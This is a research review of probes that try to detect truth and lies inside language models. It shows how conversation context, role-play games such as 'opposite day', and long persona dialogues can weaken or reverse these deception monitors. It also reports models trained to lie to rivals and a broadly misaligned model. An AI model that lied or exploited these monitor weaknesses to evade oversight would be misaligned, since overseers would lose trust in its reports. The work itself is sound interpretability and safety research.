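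McKenzie and colleagues suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of its tokens. A word like "emergency" can occur in a trivial complaint about a food delivery, and a maximum gives that word too much influence. For the invented medical probe, the choice between a maximum and a mean depends on the label. A maximum over short windows suits "mentions a medical condition", because one phrase is enough to make it true. Whether a text "is mainly about someone's health" depends on how much of it is about health, so a mean is more suitable, and a single mention of asthma in a shipping report should not raise the score much.

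The results of Kramár and colleagues apply most directly to concepts that can be identified from a short passage alone. Their test is an extreme case, because each long attack prompt is one harmful request added to a large amount of existing code. A real attacker might spread the request over several files, where a ten-token window could miss it. The main experiment covered only cyberattacks and used a proprietary model, so outsiders can't repeat it. They also tried the same designs on public datasets with an open model, Gemma-2-9B, but the training and test texts came from the same source. In those tests, ordinary attention weighting did slightly better than the rules that take a maximum.

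## Conversations that change what a direction measures

A truth probe that works on single statements can fail in a conversation in two ways. If an assistant lies and the conversation then moves on, the last token may contain little information about the lie. Reading the activations at a better position largely fixes this. A conversation can also reverse the probe's scores, so that false answers score higher than true ones. Reversals are harder to fix because researchers disagree about what the probe was measuring.

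### A lie followed by small talk

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) trained a detector on simple true and false statements, then tested it on scenarios in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct lied. The detector was 95% accurate, compared with 79% for logistic regression. In all the scenarios, the true or false statement came last.

In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) studied what happens when the conversation continues. They turned 5,202 true and false statements, such as "Paris is in Italy", on six topics into three formats of short conversation that end with an assistant telling the truth or a lie. They then made three more versions of each format by adding small talk after the statement, a fixed closing phrase, or both, which gave twelve datasets. They wrote the assistant's lines in advance,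 so "lie" here just means a false statement.

The probes read the last token of each conversation in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, at layers between 12 and 20. Each test used a topic that was missing from the training data. For example, a probe tested on cities had never seen a statement about cities. The pattern was the same in both models:

| Training data | Test data | Transfer |
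|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | Short conversations | Good |
| Plain statements | Short conversations plus small talk | Very poor |
| Short conversations | Short conversations plus small talk | Very poor |
| Short conversations plus closing phrase about lies | Small talk, then the same phrase | Much better in all three formats |
| Short conversations plus unrelated closing phrase | Small talk, then the same phrase | Better than with no phrase, worse than with the phrase about lies |

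The detector from *Truth is Universal* also did poorly when small talk followed the lie. Overfitting was a concern because each activation has 4,096 numbers and the training sets contained fewer examples. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens therefore repeated some tests using only the 100 directions along which the training data varied most. Transfer improved slightly, but the conclusions stayed the same.

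A bad threshold can't explain the failure either. For each format and topic, the researchers subtracted the average activation, which removes any shift shared by all the conversations in that group. The experiment therefore tests the direction separately from the threshold. But someone monitoring a single live conversation has no group average to subtract, so the closing phrase solves only part of the problem. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens acknowledge that a user would have to estimate the average in some other way or fit a separate constant for each format.

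### Why the closing phrase helps

In both models, later text can't affect the activations at earlier tokens, so the small talk can't have removed the lie from them. A probe applied to the token where the short conversation ended would still give exactly the same score. The failure must therefore come from applying the probe to a later token, where the activation mostly concerns the small talk.

The closing phrase is a request to judge whether the conversation contains truths or lies. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suggest that it makes the model attend to the lie again, which brings information about the lie back to the last token. Their plots fit this explanation. They plotted the longer conversations along the two directions in which the short ones varied most. Without the closing phrase, the points fell in such a small area that the researchers had to zoom in to show them. With it, the short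 and long conversations formed clouds of similar shape and size. The plots alone can't rule out that the small talk rotated the truth direction out of the plotted plane, which would also shrink the cloud.

Some of the benefit comes from ending every text in the same way. Transfer improved even with the unrelated phrase, an instruction to count the letters in the conversation, which doesn't require detecting lies. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found something similar with Llama-3.3-70B in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. A probe that read the last word of each statement had an AUROC of 0.628 on the model's own true and false answers. Training and testing the probe on the marker that ends a message instead raised the AUROC to 0.900.

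The closing phrase slightly reduced transfer between some of the short formats. A monitor could instead score the end of every assistant message, but it would then have to combine many scores, and taking the maximum would raise more false alarms as the conversation got longer. A closing phrase gives one score for the whole conversation. However, the test conversations were short and the lies simple, so it is unclear whether the phrase would still work when a conversation contains one false statement among fifty true ones.

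Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, use a closely related method. After the model answers, they ask it "Did you lie in the last message" and apply their probe to the activation at the model's "yes" or "no". They also tried asking whether the model had been honest and whether its answer was truthful. The median balanced accuracy across models was 0.82 for the original question and 0.79 for each of the others, so the exact wording may not matter much.

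### Measuring a reversal with yes/no questions

Lampinen and colleagues avoided the problem of where to read activations by asking new questions at different points in a conversation. They wrote yes/no questions with clear answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was true. They gave Gemma 3 27B every question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and read the activation at the answer. They then trained a logistic regression to separate factual answers from false ones.

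Their main measure is the margin, which adds up the following difference over all the questions in a set:

score of the factual answer − score of the false answer

Suppose the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2 on the question about sound, so the margin is 5. If a conversation lowers both scores by 4, the margin is still 5, so a shared shift can't make it negative. If the conversation instead swaps the two scores, the margin becomes −5. A general preference for "Yes" can't make the average margin negative either, because it would raise the margin for half of the questions and lower it equally for the other half.

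In the margin, a few questions with very large differences can outweigh many with small ones, so a negative total doesn't mean that every question reversed.

### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues trained the first version of the probe on questions with no earlier conversation, and a short game reversed its scores. In the game, a user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every answer. Two examples follow, and in one the model says that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica. The announcement alone greatly reduced the separation between factual and false answers, and after the examples, false answers scored higher than factual ones. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way, and both results also appeared in another model, Qwen3-14B.

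The probe had probably learned to detect the expected answer instead of the true one, since a game is unlikely to have changed how the model represents the facts. The researchers therefore retrained the probe with added opposite-day questions, labelled according to the facts, and used this more robust version for the rest of the experiments.

### What reversed and what did not

The main experiments replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One was a published dialogue about a model's consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some spiritual traditions) and eventually calls itself a god. The table compares the sign of the margin with the accuracy of Gemma's own answers.

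| Context | Questions | Gemma's accuracy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | General facts | 99.0% | Positive |
| Opposite day, first probe | General facts | 11.8% | Negative |
| Opposite day, retrained probe | General facts | 11.8% | Positive |
| Consciousness dialogue | General facts | 95.0% | Positive |
| Consciousness dialogue | Consciousness | 36.4% | Negative |
| Chakras dialogue | General facts | 95.0% | Positive |
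| Chakras dialogue | Chakras | 0% | Negative |

With no earlier conversation, Gemma answered 86.4% of the consciousness questions and 77.8% of the chakra questions correctly. Guessing would give about 50%, so a score of 0% means Gemma was consistently answering in character.

Length can't explain the reversals, because the general questions and the chakra questions came after the same conversation and the probe read the same kind of token each time. Only the subject of the question differed. This is a much better control than most studies of long text have. The general questions did have a small advantage, because the researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe still classified held-out general questions after the conversation. This probably didn't matter much, since the results were similar at every layer from about 24 to 26 onwards.

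The boundary between general questions and those on the conversation's subject isn't sharp. Gemma's accuracy on questions about its own identity, such as whether it is a language model, fell from 90.0% to 63.3% after the chakras dialogue. Some of the labels are also disputable, such as "no" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious sensations). The researchers included the more extreme chakras dialogue partly because its questions have less ambiguous answers.

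Several variations help to show which features of a conversation matter:

- **Gemma's own replies.** The researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness dialogue and let Gemma write the answers. The margin reversed in much the same way.
- **Stories.** A user asked for a science-fiction story, and the model's message contained one. After a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name had a somewhat larger effect, but still much less than the dialogues.
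- **Smaller models.** The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion version showed little change. The smallest model may simply be worse at using context.
- **A correction.** After the chakras dialogue, a user told the model that it was being evaluated and asked it to report any problems with its answers. The model criticised what it had written, and the margin on chakra questions moved most of the way back towards factual answers without becoming positive again.

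The stories suggest that exposure to false text isn't enough to reverse the probe, at least when the text is clearly fiction. However, Lampinen and colleagues tested only two stories and a handful of conversations, which they list as a limitation. Each conversation needs its own set of questions, and these sets may be small, since the percentages would fit 22 questions about consciousness and as few as 9 about chakras.

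### Three explanations

The direction may track what the model treats as true, and the conversation may have changed this. It may instead track what someone in the model's current role would believe. A third possibility is that the probe only ever measured something that coincided with truth in the training questions.

A toy example shows why the training data don't settle this. Suppose the activation at a factual answer contains three numbers. "Fact" is 1 if the answer matches what the model has learned about the world, "reply" is 1 if the model would give that answer, and "role" is 1 if the character the model is playing would believe it. Each is −1 otherwise. The table shows the scores of three probes, with their weights on fact, reply and role in brackets. False answers get the same scores with the opposite sign.

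| Question | Fact | Reply | Role | Mostly reply (1, 3, 1) | Mostly role (1, 1, 2) | Mostly fact (3, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| General fact on opposite day | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Chakra question after the chakras dialogue | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −2 | 1 |

All three probes classify ordinary questions perfectly. The first behaves like the probe that reversed on opposite day. Adding opposite-day questions to the training data rules out this probe, but the other two still fit the data, because someone who plays the game still knows the real answers. The "mostly role" probe then reverses after the chakras dialogue, as the retrained probe did. If the model's view had really changed, "fact" would also become −1 in the last row, and the "mostly fact" probe would reverse too.

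The opposite-day result weakens the case that the model's view changed, because a truth probe can reverse even when the conversation gives no reason to revise the model's knowledge. But it doesn't rule out a changed view in the chakras dialogue, where the retrained probe also reversed.

A role-swapping dialogue provides better evidence for role-play. In a script written by another model, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung depending on which side Gemma was playing. If these swings reflected Gemma's view, that view would have to change with almost every message, which seems unlikely. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that role-play explains their findings better than a change in the model's knowledge or beliefs. The partial recovery after a single correction also supports this explanation.

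The role-swapping dialogue doesn't help to separate "role" from "reply", since the two sides would also give different answers. Opposite day partly separates them. The retrained probe ranked factual answers higher even though only 11.8% of Gemma's own answers were factual, so it can't simply be detecting what Gemma is about to say. But it may have learned to ignore only this game, in which case a different way of reversing Gemma's replies could still reverse the probe's ranking.

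### Testing probes on characters with false beliefs

Von Klinski and colleagues tested much the same question in single exchanges, also using Gemma 3 27B among their models. They used one-line prompts to make models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the *Star Trek* universe. For each of 1,486 questions, they collected the model's normal, correct answer and the character's false one. They placed both answers after the character's prompt, so the prompt gave no clue to which was true.

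Their own probe learned from simple facts and from questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, which closely resembles the opposite-day training. They compared it with eight methods from earlier work. In one further test, a prompt describes a character called Nora who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her. These are some of the AUROCs on Gemma 3 27B:

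| Training data | Answers after their own prompts | Both after the character's prompt | Nora test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and instructions to answer wrongly | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.999 |
| Facts only, in chat format | 0.735 | 0.668 | 0.000 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.982 | 0.201 | 0.601 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.962 | 0.595 | 0.799 |
| Pairs of true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.885 | 0.934 | 1.000 |

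An AUROC of 0.000 in the Nora test means that the probe trained on facts alone followed Nora's belief every time. When the training data also included questions with an instruction to answer wrongly, the probe followed the facts almost every time. (The full probe was also trained on a third topic, but on Llama-3.3-70B it did equally well without that topic.) In the toy example's terms, the extra questions seem to have produced a "mostly fact" probe, whereas the probe that Lampinen and colleagues trained with similar questions reversed.

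Several differences between the two studies could explain this. A one-line prompt probably has a weaker effect than a long dialogue in which the model has already made the character's claims. Von Klinski and colleagues also read the marker at the end of the message instead of the word "Yes" or "No". The wording of the longer answers may also have helped their probe, which could partly separate them by tone. For example, the correct answer about the moon landing refers to "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus", while the conspiracy theorist's begins "It's obvious". The two answers in the Nora test differ only in the number, so a probe can't separate them by tone, but the test covers only simple arithmetic.

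Even the best probes did poorly on some characters. When both answers came after the character's prompt, the researchers' own probe on Gemma 3 had an AUROC of only 0.693 for a wizard from the *Harry Potter* books. On all three models, the lowest score was for a fictional character. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the training data describe these fictional worlds in such detail that facts about them have become entangled with facts about the real world.

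On the newer Gemma 4 31B, the AUROC of the "Did you lie?" method fell from 1.000 to 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Asking the model to judge its own honesty puts a judgement at the end of the text, but it may be the character's judgement. A closing phrase could therefore solve the problem of where to read the representations, but the probe could still give the wrong answer during role-play.

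### Role-play that barely moved the probe

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found much smaller effects of role-play. They had Llama-3.3-70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and the model identified itself as the character in every check. They then scored false statements that people of the time believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and compared them with false statements on the same topics that people of the time would have rejected.

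For all 15 historical characters, the character's false beliefs scored higher along the truth direction, relative to the other false statements, with the prompt than without it. But the shift was small, and the character's beliefs still scored close to the other falsehoods.

The probe in this study read the end of a statement in the user's message. Sturgeon and colleagues report that placing statements in the model's message instead, where the model might be more likely to treat them as its own, made no significant difference. The choice of layer mattered much more. They had trained the probe on plain text without chat format. In chat format, it still ranked true statements above false ones at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92, but it was no better than chance between layers 24 and 30.

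A system prompt that describes Darwin also differs from a long dialogue about chakras. Neither Sturgeon and colleagues nor von Klinski and colleagues replayed the original conversations, so their results limit how widely the reversal applies but do not contradict it. Von Klinski and colleagues name role-play that develops gradually over a long conversation as future work.

Sturgeon and colleagues also offer a way to recognise a real change of view. They wrote a false claim as if the model had said it, challenged it, and checked whether the model stood by it. Models fine-tuned to speak as a historical character defended the character's false beliefs only 14% of the time. Another Llama model, which had become broadly misaligned after harmful training, defended false claims 56% of the time. For the claims most affected, the probe's scores had also moved more than five times as far in that model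 as in the character models. Challenging Gemma in the same way after the chakras dialogue would help show whether its view had changed or it was only playing along.

### Is the true answer still there?

A network may still encode the true answer when a probe's output is reversed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit correctly to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival.

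In conversations with allies, the true bit always matches the answer the game requires, so a probe trained on these conversations could be measuring either. The two are always opposite in conversations with rivals. There, at the last layer of a Gemma-2-9B model trained to play the game, the probe's average AUROC was 0.006 for the true bit, and so 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the true bit on the same activations.

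The true bit equals the required answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. No weighted sum of only the required answer and whether the user is a rival can reproduce this rule, so the true bit must have been available to the second probe in some other form. Jayabahu cautions that this probe had about twice as much training data and may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. The chakra case is harder because the facts had to come from Gemma's training.

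Lampinen and colleagues don't report training a probe on chakra questions after the chakras dialogue, so we don't know whether a different direction would still have identified the factual answers. Training on chakra questions alone wouldn't test this, because a probe could succeed by learning to reverse the character's beliefs. The training set would also need questions that the character answers correctly.

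Retraining a probe for each new conversation can itself create a misleading reversal. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B the game with 14 variants of the instructions. Probes retrained on the ally conversations for each variant had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on the rival conversations. A single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same variants. Both comparisons used the same model weights and test activations, so the retraining caused the apparent reversals.

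### Do truth probes identify beliefs?

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) had already questioned, on empirical and conceptual grounds, whether probes could identify a model's beliefs. They showed that classifiers trained to detect lies may fail on negated statements. On any account of belief, someone who believes that Paris is in France should reject "Paris is not in France". A probe that classifies both sentences as true is measuring something other than belief, such as how familiar the combination of words is.

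Later researchers removed this fault by adding negated statements to the training data. Opposite day exposed another fault, which more training data also removed. It is hard to know whether any faults remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 in all three tests that von Klinski and colleagues designed to expose false substitutes for truth, but it still failed badly when both answers followed the character's prompt. They conclude that other substitutes probably remain undiscovered.

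A general truth direction may still exist. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes for five kinds of truth transferred well to one another but failed to detect sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the domains together performed well on each. The probes trained on narrower sets had missed a direction that the representations already contained, as had probes trained on short answers in Obeso and colleagues' work on invented facts.

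The dispute is also partly about which label a probe should match. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says in its normal role as an assistant. By that definition, a probe that follows the flat-earther character's beliefs is wrong, but it would be useful to someone who wants to know which character the model is playing. Calling the probe's output "the model's belief" leaves unclear whether the belief is the assistant's or the character's.

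A belief should also affect what a model does. The main experiments of Lampinen and colleagues can't show that the direction does this, because the researchers read the activation after the answer was already in the text, so it could not have caused that answer. They acknowledge this, and add that asking the question may itself change the role the model is playing. They also haven't established the mechanism behind the reversals.

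They did test a related direction, read just before the answer, by moving the activations along it. With no earlier conversation, this made Gemma more likely to say "yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakras dialogue, the same change made it more likely to say "no". But on consciousness questions, the effect was roughly the same before and after the dialogue, even though the truth probe had reversed there too.
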